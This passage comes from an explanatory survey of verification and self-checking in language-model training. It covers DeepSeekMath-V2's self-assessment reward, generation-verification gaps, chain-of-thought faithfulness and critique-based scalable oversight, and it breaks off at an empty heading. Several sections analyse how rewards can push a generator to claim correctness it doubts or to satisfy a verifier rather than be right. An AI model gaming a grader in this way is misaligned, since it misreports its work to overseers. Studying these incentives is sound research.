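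A reward for the proof alone would already encourage the generator to repair flaws it knows about. The self-assessment term also gives it practice in finding flaws, even on problems it cannot yet solve. If all 16 proofs in a GRPO group are fatally flawed, a reward for the proof alone gives the model nothing to learn from. With the self-assessment term, if four of the 16 responses report their flaws, those four receive 0.24 and the others receive 0. GRPO scales rewards within the group, so the four get the same advantage, +1.73, as four right answers among 12 wrong ones.

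The honesty this can teach is limited because the generator has to match the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses an error and gives a proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the error and scores the proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76 instead of 1.

The reward also does little to encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose its proof has a 40% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of being fatally flawed. If the generator gives itself a 1, it earns the full self-assessment reward 40% of the time. If it gives itself a 0, it earns that reward only when the proof is flawed and its analysis identifies a real error. A generator that can find the error in half of its flawed proofs would succeed 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the time. It therefore does better on average by calling the proof correct, even though the proof is probably wrong.

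The requirement to identify a real error does reduce the reward for calling every solution wrong. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, used a simpler scheme without this requirement to train small models on problems with reference answers. Each response contains a solution and a verdict on it. The reward is 1 for a right solution that the model calls right, 0.5 for a right one it calls wrong, 0.25 for a wrong one it calls wrong, and 0 for a wrong one it calls right. The reward does not depend on the reasons given for the verdict. A model that solves 10% of the problems would receive an average reward of 0.275 by calling every solution wrong, compared with 0.10 by calling every one right. Calling every solution wrong gives the higher reward until accuracy reaches one third. DeepSeek's meta-verifier makes this strategy less rewarding, because an analysis that reports only false errors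 receives no self-assessment reward. However, writing the solution and verdict in one pass, as the simpler scheme does, took only 51% to 71% of the training time of methods that handle them separately.

### Repeated revision and the contest results

DeepSeekMath-V2 can write at most 128,000 tokens, or fragments of text, in one response. On hard problems, it sometimes identified its proof as invalid but had no room left to repair it. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the model its previous proof and self-analysis and asked for a new version. They repeated this until the model gave its proof a full score or had made eight attempts. They ran this process 32 times independently on each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

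The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. The proof with the highest self-score was much better than the average of the 32 proofs, so the self-scores helped identify good proofs. But DeepSeek's own final verifier judged the quality by majority vote over 32 analyses, so part of the gain may only reflect the generator learning to satisfy verifiers of this kind.

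For the hardest contest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, the search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report errors. The model writes a new proof from each pair, up to 512 per round. The search ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses. If each new proof also receives 64 analyses, the same model writes about 8,250 proofs and more than half a million analyses in a full search for a single problem.

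Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. These were the results in late 2025:

| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model reached gold-medal level in both olympiads and scored 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human participant. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included their solutions.

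The expert grades are better evidence of accurate self-checking than the refinement experiment, because they do not depend on DeepSeek's verifier. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The three contests contain only 24 problems, so this evidence is limited. NVIDIA's Nemotron verifier was less reliable on the 2026 Olympiad problems that its system failed to solve.

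It is also unclear how much the self-assessment reward contributed. The search relied on thousands of separate analyses, which might have helped even a generator that was poor at assessing itself within a single response. Shao and colleagues do not report how a generator trained on the proof score alone performs in the same search.

### Does learning to check improve answering?

A more direct test is to train a model only to check its own answers and then see whether it answers better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when its answer matched the reference answer. They had a second copy solve problems and then judge one of its own solutions, but rewarded it only for judging correctly whether the answer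 was right.

The researchers drew the solutions for checking from many different problems and balanced them so that half were right and half wrong. Otherwise a model could do well by always giving the more common verdict. They also dropped problems on which every solution was wrong. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with batches of the same size. A third copy alternated between the two tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

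| Model size (parameters) | Trained to answer | Trained to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to check solutions improved its answers about as much as training it to answer. One likely reason is that checking a solution often requires solving the problem again. When the model reaches the right verdict this way, the reward strengthens some of the skills it uses to answer.

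The averages do not show that the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse on the 2025 AIME competition when trained to check (11.7%) than when trained to answer (18.1%). On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, it did better when trained to check (74.7%) than when trained to answer (70.9%). Training on checking alone may be less useful where the main difficulty is finding a solution at all.

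Matching the usual training to answer is also a modest achievement here, because that training did little for at least the smallest model. Its majority vote over 32 answers scored 52.2% on MATH500 before either kind of training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to check.

The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions. At the largest size, solutions averaged 1,152 tokens from the model trained to check and 4,458 from the model trained to answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-timed checking, which would avoid repeated or pointless checks. Alternatively, training for right answers may have lengthened the solutions, while training for right verdicts left them closer to their original length. To support their explanation, Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue. The model trained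 to check reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the one trained to answer.

The reverse effect, of answer training on checking, was weaker. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1. Training to answer left the smallest model's accuracy as a judge at about 46% and lowered the middle one's from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to check raised them to 62.3% and 65.7%. The largest model was nearly as accurate after training to answer (68.8%) as after training to check (69.5%). The claim that learning to answer does not teach checking therefore has good support in the two smaller models but much less in the largest.

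The study also tested a training order similar to DeepSeek's recipe, in which the generator starts each round of training from the verifier's weights. Chen and colleagues trained models on checking for 400 steps, then on answering for 600. Compared with training on answering alone, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in the smallest model and 0.6 in the middle one, but lowered it by 0.2 in the largest. Alternating between the two tasks worked better at all three sizes. These are small effects in small models. The experiment supports training the two skills together, but every label came from a reference answer, so it does not show that the benefit survives when another model supplies the labels.

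### Does the written reasoning do the checking?

A reasoning model's chain of thought often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check that". These phrases are not the same as checking, and some appear when there is little to correct. *First Try Matters* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory reflections, which leave the answer unchanged, from corrective ones, which turn a wrong answer into a right one. After reaching an answer, models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful.

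A model can also correct an error without showing the correction in its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. In one example, the reasoning carried the error through and concluded $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the error in this way in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, and corrected it in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

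The models might have remembered the answers, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with newly written problems and the second by hiding the question, so that the models had only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent correction persisted in both tests. But hiding the question does not fully rule out that the models solved the problem again, because the reasoning may restate much of it.

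The models were far worse at correcting their own errors. Without inserted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. The other three models did no better. This makes sense because an inserted error is one the model would not normally make, whereas its own errors often come from something it doesn't know or has misunderstood. Tests with inserted errors, including the one by Chen and colleagues, therefore probably overstate how well a model will catch its own.

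Phan and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the correction by changing the model's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity when it silently corrected an error and its activity when there was nothing to correct. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity while it worked raised its accuracy on problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The benefit was small on ordinary problems. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, which is one more question out of 30.

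A model may therefore have some unused ability to correct its errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes evidence that models correct errors more readily in outside text than in their own, and that adding the word "Wait" can prompt them to correct themselves. The research it cites attributes the problem to a shortage of worked corrections in the training data. If that is right, DeepSeek's self-assessment reward may work partly by bringing out an ability the generator already had.

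Training on final answers can also produce reasoning that has little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. For the first measure, causal importance, they cut the chain of thought off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k of the T tokens of reasoning, then:

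causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its final answer a 90% probability before reasoning and that probability never changes, the causal importance is 0. If the probability stays at 10% for nine tenths of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, the causal importance is about 0.48 out of a maximum of 1.

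Their other measure, sufficiency, is meant to test whether someone else could follow the reasoning. They removed the answer from the chain of thought and had GPT-4o mini predict it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both predictions agree. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward for right answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 of the puzzles. The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. Where both measures had been low, this version did better by an average of 5 points. On the other puzzles, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. The reward for right answers thus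 did not distinguish between tasks where the chain of thought was useful and tasks where it contributed little.

On eight puzzles where causal importance and sufficiency had both been near zero, the researchers trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model, then applied the same reinforcement learning. This raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65, and accuracy rose as well. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, without examples from a stronger model and with little change in accuracy.

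A proof generator has less room for reasoning that doesn't contribute to its result, because the verifier scores the written argument itself. An invalid proof receives no reward, even if the model can otherwise identify the theorem as true. But DeepSeek's reward does not ensure that the model uses its self-analysis to revise the proof. The model might improve a proof just as much by writing a new one from scratch.

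Stechly and colleagues tested that possibility with GPT-4, using an exact program to check each solution. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 38% of the problems when the feedback was only that its previous attempt was wrong, and 34% when the feedback listed every error. It solved 40% when it started over each time without feedback, for up to 15 attempts. Detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the feedback identified the first error. Fresh attempts there reached 68%.

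Trained self-correction has done better in a comparison of this kind. Kumar and colleagues allowed their model 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points over a single attempt with 32 fresh solutions, and by 10.5 points with 16 fresh solutions and one revision of each, so revising attempts helped that model more than making new ones.

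## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

A verification loop can improve on its generator only if the verifier can recognise answers that are better than those the generator usually gives. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a Sudoku may take many attempts, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Researchers often generalise from such puzzles to the claim that verification is easier than generation, and they measure the difference as the generation-verification gap.

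### Defining the gap

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the difference between two averages. G is the expected quality of a single answer from the model, and V_N is the expected quality of the answer the same model picks from N independent attempts.

gap = V_N − G

A model has a generation-verification gap if this difference is positive for some N. The measure of quality must come from outside the model, for example from a reference answer or a stronger judge.

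A simple case shows what the number means. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the model picks one of two. When exactly one of them is right, the model picks it with probability s. The definition then gives:

gap = p(1 − p)(2s − 1)

If p is 50% and s is 60%, the gap is 5 percentage points, and a perfect judge would raise it to 25. So a positive gap shows only that the model chooses better than chance, not that judging is easy. The gap can also be small when the judge is perfect. If p is 2% or 98%, the gap cannot exceed about 2 points, because the two answers are nearly always both wrong or both right.

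### A hard search with a quick check

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much harder finding an answer can be than checking it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always go to different places. The conjecture was that points far apart then go to different places too.

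The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map takes three numbers to three numbers:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Part of this takes seconds to check. For the second point, the third formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is the required 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

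In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called verifying the counterexample extremely quick, but thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three formulas have 360 in total. These coefficients must satisfy about 1,300 equations at once for the Jacobian determinant to be constant. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation that makes the cancellation less surprising, so the search is easier for someone with the right idea.

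The check is quick because one counterexample refutes a conjecture. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote. Proving it would require an argument that covers every possible map, and a reader would have to check all of it.

### Models choosing among their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues made an early systematic measurement in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had models score their own answers, kept the answers above a threshold, and measured how much better these were on average than the full set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results depended heavily on how the model gave its verdict. When the Qwen-1.5 models reasoned before a yes/no verdict, the relative gap, a scaled version of this improvement, was about zero for the smallest model, 4.0% at 7 billion parameters and 3.4% at 72 billion. With a multiple-choice verdict, it was 7.5% at 7 billion and 4.6%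 at 72 billion, but −6.1% at 14 billion, meaning that the model's own selection made its answers worse on average.

Motwani and colleagues tested whether judging is easier than producing in short fiction, where there is no right answer. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen story against stories the researchers had set aside. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons from N = 2 onwards. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for the larger model at every N. Judging took a fair amount of computation, since choosing among eight stories this way requires 28 comparisons.

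The weak point of this test is that another language model decides which story is better. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both favour ornate prose, for example, choosing the more ornate story will count as good judgement. Some indirect evidence suggests that shared taste doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used Qwen3-4B's comparisons as a training reward, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

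### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

A model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it again when it checks the answer. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters with 37 models on nine tasks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. They then had 12 models make up to ten attempts at an answer, stopping when a verifier accepted one, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

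Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the tasks did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training for reasoning made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems, but it lowered their gain from checking themselves and raised their gain from checking other families.

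Part of this difference probably comes from how the comparison is set up. If a model is right 90% of the time, no verifier can raise its accuracy by more than 10 points. A strong model checking itself therefore has little room to improve, whereas the other families include weak models with far more. A strong model's remaining errors also tend to be on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. But Lu and colleagues also found that, among pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and raised accuracy less when the two models' solutions resembled each other. Similar models may also be similar in ability, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it fits the overlapping errors that other researchers have found in proof checking.

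Strong reasoning models may also gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their answers. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which are a weak sign of real checking. These appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The gap between a single answer and a selected one will shrink if the model learns to select before it answers. That could also explain why Qwen3 showed a clear gap in fiction and almost none here, since a story gives the model less to check along the way.

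The gains also depended on the task. They were larger for competition and school mathematics, Sudoku, and a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that make a formula true. They were smaller for questions about science, social science and common knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. They were also smaller for matrix multiplication, since the usual way to check the product is to multiply the matrices again.

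### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Under some conditions, models can still show a gap between judging and producing answers to factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using training text that stated each fact in ten ways but contained no questions. They then tested whether the models could supply the answer, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. They averaged the scores for confirming and rejecting, so a model that guesses scores 50%.

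All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and at one stage some verified well above chance but almost never produced the answer. With more training, the gap between verifying and producing usually closed. Training the models on unrelated facts opened it again, because their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

Commercial models showed the same order. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognise nor give the answer for the most obscure facts, could only recognise it for better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year. The researchers could not control these models' training data, so this part of the study shows only a correlation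 between these abilities and how much people write about a topic.

A gap of this kind may not help in a loop. If a model can recognise the right share price but never proposes it, then p is zero in the formula above. Choosing among the model's own answers can't yield the right price, so someone else would have to supply the candidates.

A model that verifies answers supplied from outside may accept outdated ones that it would rarely produce itself. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training text, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. When asked to verify, however, they accepted both. Accepting both would do little harm when a model checks its own answers, but it would make the model a poor verifier for a person or another model that still gives the old answer.

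### The dispute over a general rule

LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, has hosted a long argument about whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Those who think it is often cite the belief, held by most computer scientists, that P ≠ NP. This means, roughly, that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it cannot quickly solve. Critics reply that this belief concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

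This example makes an uneven comparison between writing one easy program and judging all possible programs. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously stop and ask for another. They can also ask for evidence. Finding out whether 8,051 is the product of two primes takes some searching, and for a number with hundreds of digits the search may be hopeless. But whoever made the number by multiplying two primes can supply them, and it is quick to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A proof works the same way, since its author has to give the reasons along with the conclusion.

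Asking for clarity protects the buyer from work that looks doubtful, but less so from a flaw hidden in work that looks clear. An attacker can concentrate on one weak spot, while the verifier has to examine everything. Supporters answer that the buyer can usually confirm a flaw once a second reviewer points to it, so the hard part is finding it.

Much of the disagreement is over how many errors are tolerable. Suppose a verifier independently catches 95% of flawed changes to a program. Out of 100 flawed changes, it will miss about five. If each flaw is a nuisance, the verifier has still prevented most of the harm. But if any one flaw would let an attacker take over the system, the verifier must catch all 100, and it has only a 0.6% chance of doing so. Best-of-N tests measure average quality, so they provide evidence about the first situation but very little about the second.

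*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a LessWrong post, extends the argument to everyday goods. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who, in the post's account, expects people to delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. The post expresses doubt that this will usually work, because buyers already fail to notice serious defects in most of what they own. They don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the defects. The post also describes a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. Even after the product fails, a worker who made one connector may be unable to tell whether that connector was at fault.

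These examples are stronger evidence against the claim that verification is easy than against the claim that it is easier than generation. A buyer who misses a refrigerator's defects would be unlikely to build a better one. One commenter on the post gives a more direct exception to the second claim. People who write their own code can stick to methods they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever methods someone else chose. Both sides argue mainly from examples, and the author concedes that testing the claim about goods would take detailed research into many different products.

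### Judging items and listing them

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a difference between judging and listing answers that does not depend on hidden flaws or hard problems. They showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed every word that fitted the rule. They repeated the test with whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3". The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model includes wrong items or leaves out right ones. A perfect score is 1.

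| Qwen2.5 model | Words, judged | Words, listed | Numbers, judged | Numbers, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

This appears to support the claim that judging is easier, since the models knew which items belonged but could not reliably produce the full list. But a verification loop needs a verifier, such as a marking scheme or a set of software tests, to define which answers are acceptable. Writing one is a generation task, so models can't be relied on to include every criterion, even those they would recognize as belonging.

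One study had four Qwen2.5 models check solutions to 164 programming problems. When the models judged solutions directly, they scored between 0.74 and 0.90. When they wrote tests instead, the tests caught at least 94% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of right ones. Of the test sets examined from the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but expected the wrong output somewhere. The model had chosen reasonable inputs but miscalculated what a correct program should return.

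Missing items are also hard for a reviewer to spot. When the researchers planted errors in lists, models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After correction for false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, though the latter was too uncertain to rule out zero. A reviewer can see a wrong item on the page and question it, but to notice a missing one it has to think of the item, which the first model failed to do.

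These models answered without a chain of thought, which explains part of the result. GPT-5.1's gap on the word lists fell from 0.26 to 0.01 when it could reason first. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing software tests. It reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

Another remedy was to discard every test set that rejected a known correct solution. This cut false rejections from 58–92%, depending on the model, to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the test sets. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the known solution's outputs saved many of the others. Both methods require a correct solution, so they cannot help with a problem that nobody has solved.

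### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence suggests that models can often choose a better answer than they would typically give, if their attempts differ in quality and the task allows a check that is simpler than solving it again. This average advantage is smaller when a strong model checks its own work, and it does not guarantee that the model will catch a rare or deliberately hidden error.

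The claim that judging is easier is also much safer for what an answer contains than for what it omits. Mathematical proof is a favourable case because a verifier can examine the written evidence one step at a time. But a proof is correct only if every step holds and no case is missing, and a missing case has no line to examine. The failed proof that n² + n is always even, for example, omitted a case, although all three of its calculations were right.

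## Is confirming an error easier than finding one?

DeepSeek's meta-verifier rests on the premise that checking a reported error is easier than finding it. A flawed proof that expert annotators had accepted shows why this is plausible. The proof concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, and it includes the claim that every cut between them runs all the way across. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) refutes this claim with a square made up of one wide rectangle above two smaller squares. The cut between the smaller squares stops at the wide rectangle, and no three pieces share a corner. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to suspect the right sentence and then think of such an example, but a reviewer who is given both can check them in seconds.

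Many complaints are harder to check. "This step needs more justification" identifies a step but gives no evidence that it is wrong, so the reader still has to work out whether it follows. Even a real error may not matter if the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested an early version of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to write short critiques of such summaries. They also asked people to write summaries with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Other people then looked for flaws, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the best model. These readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The assisted readers did not simply accept the model's critiques.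 The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted readers.

People can make use of critiques they would not have thought of. The evidence that critiques are easier to judge than summaries was weaker. When people compared two critiques, they agreed on the better one about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. Neither critiques nor summaries have an objective standard of quality, so some of this disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

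Saunders and colleagues also give an argument from complexity theory. Suppose a person can make only quick checks, while a model has unlimited computing power. If the model supplies only answers, the person can judge only those that are quick to check. If a second model finds a flaw whenever one exists, the person can also judge answers too long to check in full, by examining the flaw it reports. Critiques of critiques extend the range further. But the argument requires a critic that never misses a flaw, and no actual model meets that condition.

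Their own experiments show that a model can detect that a summary is poor without being able to say why. The experiments compared two ways for a model to choose the better of two answers. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques and counted only flaws that a person or an exact program confirmed. For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension, where a critique only has to identify a wrong digit or a wrong answer. A procedure that acts only on confirmed errors will therefore ignore a model's estimate that a summary is flawed if the model can't identify the flaw.

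### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage repeats at higher levels. Two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers and gives a verdict on the question. A second-level critic reads two such critiques and the original answers, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques and everything before them. The researchers scored everyone on the original question, so the experiment measures how well people answer after reading earlier work, and only indirectly how well they judge a critique.

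The first experiment involved only people, 32 graduates who took five tests of 64 questions each. A second-level critique draws on five pieces of work, so the researchers compared it with majority votes that took the same effort, among either five answers or three critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Best vote with equal effort |
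|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, but voting with the same effort produced most of the gain. Second-level critics beat the best vote by 4 points in mathematics and by an average of 1.4 points across the five tests, which is less than one question in 64. On the two tests that continued to a third level, accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English (3.9 points above the best vote with equal effort) and 93.8% in mathematics (2.6 points above).

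In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and all the earlier critiques, and a person wrote only the final critique. The questions were harder, and people working alone answered fewer of them correctly than either model did.

| Test and model | Person alone | Person as critic | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
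| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they reviewed, which is encouraging for human supervision of stronger models. But accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four settings, and from the first to the second in the other. If these tests also had 64 questions, each drop amounts to between one and three questions, so the drops may be due to chance, as may the smaller gains.

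In the third experiment, models wrote both the answers and the critiques, and critiques at any level rarely improved much on the first answers. One reason is that the critics tended to follow whatever their inputs agreed on. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) still gave the right answer in 13.6% of its first-level critiques. When both critiques it was given were wrong, its second-level critique was right 4.8% of the time, and the figure fell to 2.7% at the third level. Qwen2.5 (14 billion) nearly always followed a shared error from the first level onwards. When one input was right and the other wrong, it gave the right answer only 52% to 56% of the time, about what choosing between them at random would give. These are small, older models, and newer ones may be less likely to follow inputs that agree.

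### Searching widely, then confirming

Wen and colleagues asked their critics to judge a whole question at every level. A verifier can instead search a solution for possible errors and then check each one separately. Nie and colleagues built such a system, OSVerify, for research problems in which few candidate solutions are correct and experts have little time to review them. It is designed to maximize the true rejection rate (TNR) while keeping the false rejection rate (FNR), the share of correct solutions it rejects, below a fixed limit.

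The reason for this aim is the cost of expert review. If a share p of the candidates is right and experts read every solution that passes, then for each right solution they find:

reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 stands for the right solution, and the fraction is the number of wrong solutions that pass for every right one. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 20 are right and 19 of those pass, so p is 2% and the FNR is 5%. A verifier that rejects 35.9% of the 980 wrong solutions lets 628 of them through, so the experts read 647 solutions to find 19 right ones, or about 34 for each. Raising the TNR to 62.3% reduces this to about 20. Without a verifier, they would read 50 for each right one. For them to read only two, the verifier would have to reject about 98% of wrong solutions.

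OSVerify examines a solution in four steps:

1. **Splitting.** A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, then divides each part again. With the standard two rounds, this gives up to seven pieces, namely the whole solution, its halves and its quarters.
2. **Error proposal.** For each piece, a proposer reads the problem and the full solution but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors, with the text in question, the reason it may be wrong and the effect on the result.
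3. **Error validation.** A validator reads the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and labels the error not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times, and the share of "substantial" labels is the error's score.
4. **Decision.** The solution's score is the highest score of any proposed error, or zero if there are none. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

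OSVerify uses the maximum score because one fatal error invalidates a proof. If three proposed errors receive 1, 3 and 15 of the 16 votes, the solution scores 15/16. Averaging would give about 0.4, because the two weak complaints would dilute the score of the serious error. But under the maximum-score rule, each additional complaint raises the chance of rejecting a correct solution. If a correct solution attracts five false complaints, each with an independent 2% chance of reaching the threshold, OSVerify will reject it about 10% of the time.

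Models that search for errors often report false ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that models given prompts tuned to detect errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed model-written critiques of AI agents and rated only 43% to 63% of them fully accurate, depending on the task and the model. Models from early 2025 did even worse on published papers. The best one tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

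Nie and colleagues also trained a validator with GRPO on 1,687 proposed errors. They labeled every error proposed in a correct solution as false or minor. For wrong solutions, a model given a reference answer judged each proposed error five times, and the researchers kept those it judged substantial at least three times. The validator therefore needs reference answers during training but not afterwards.

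### How much the second check helps

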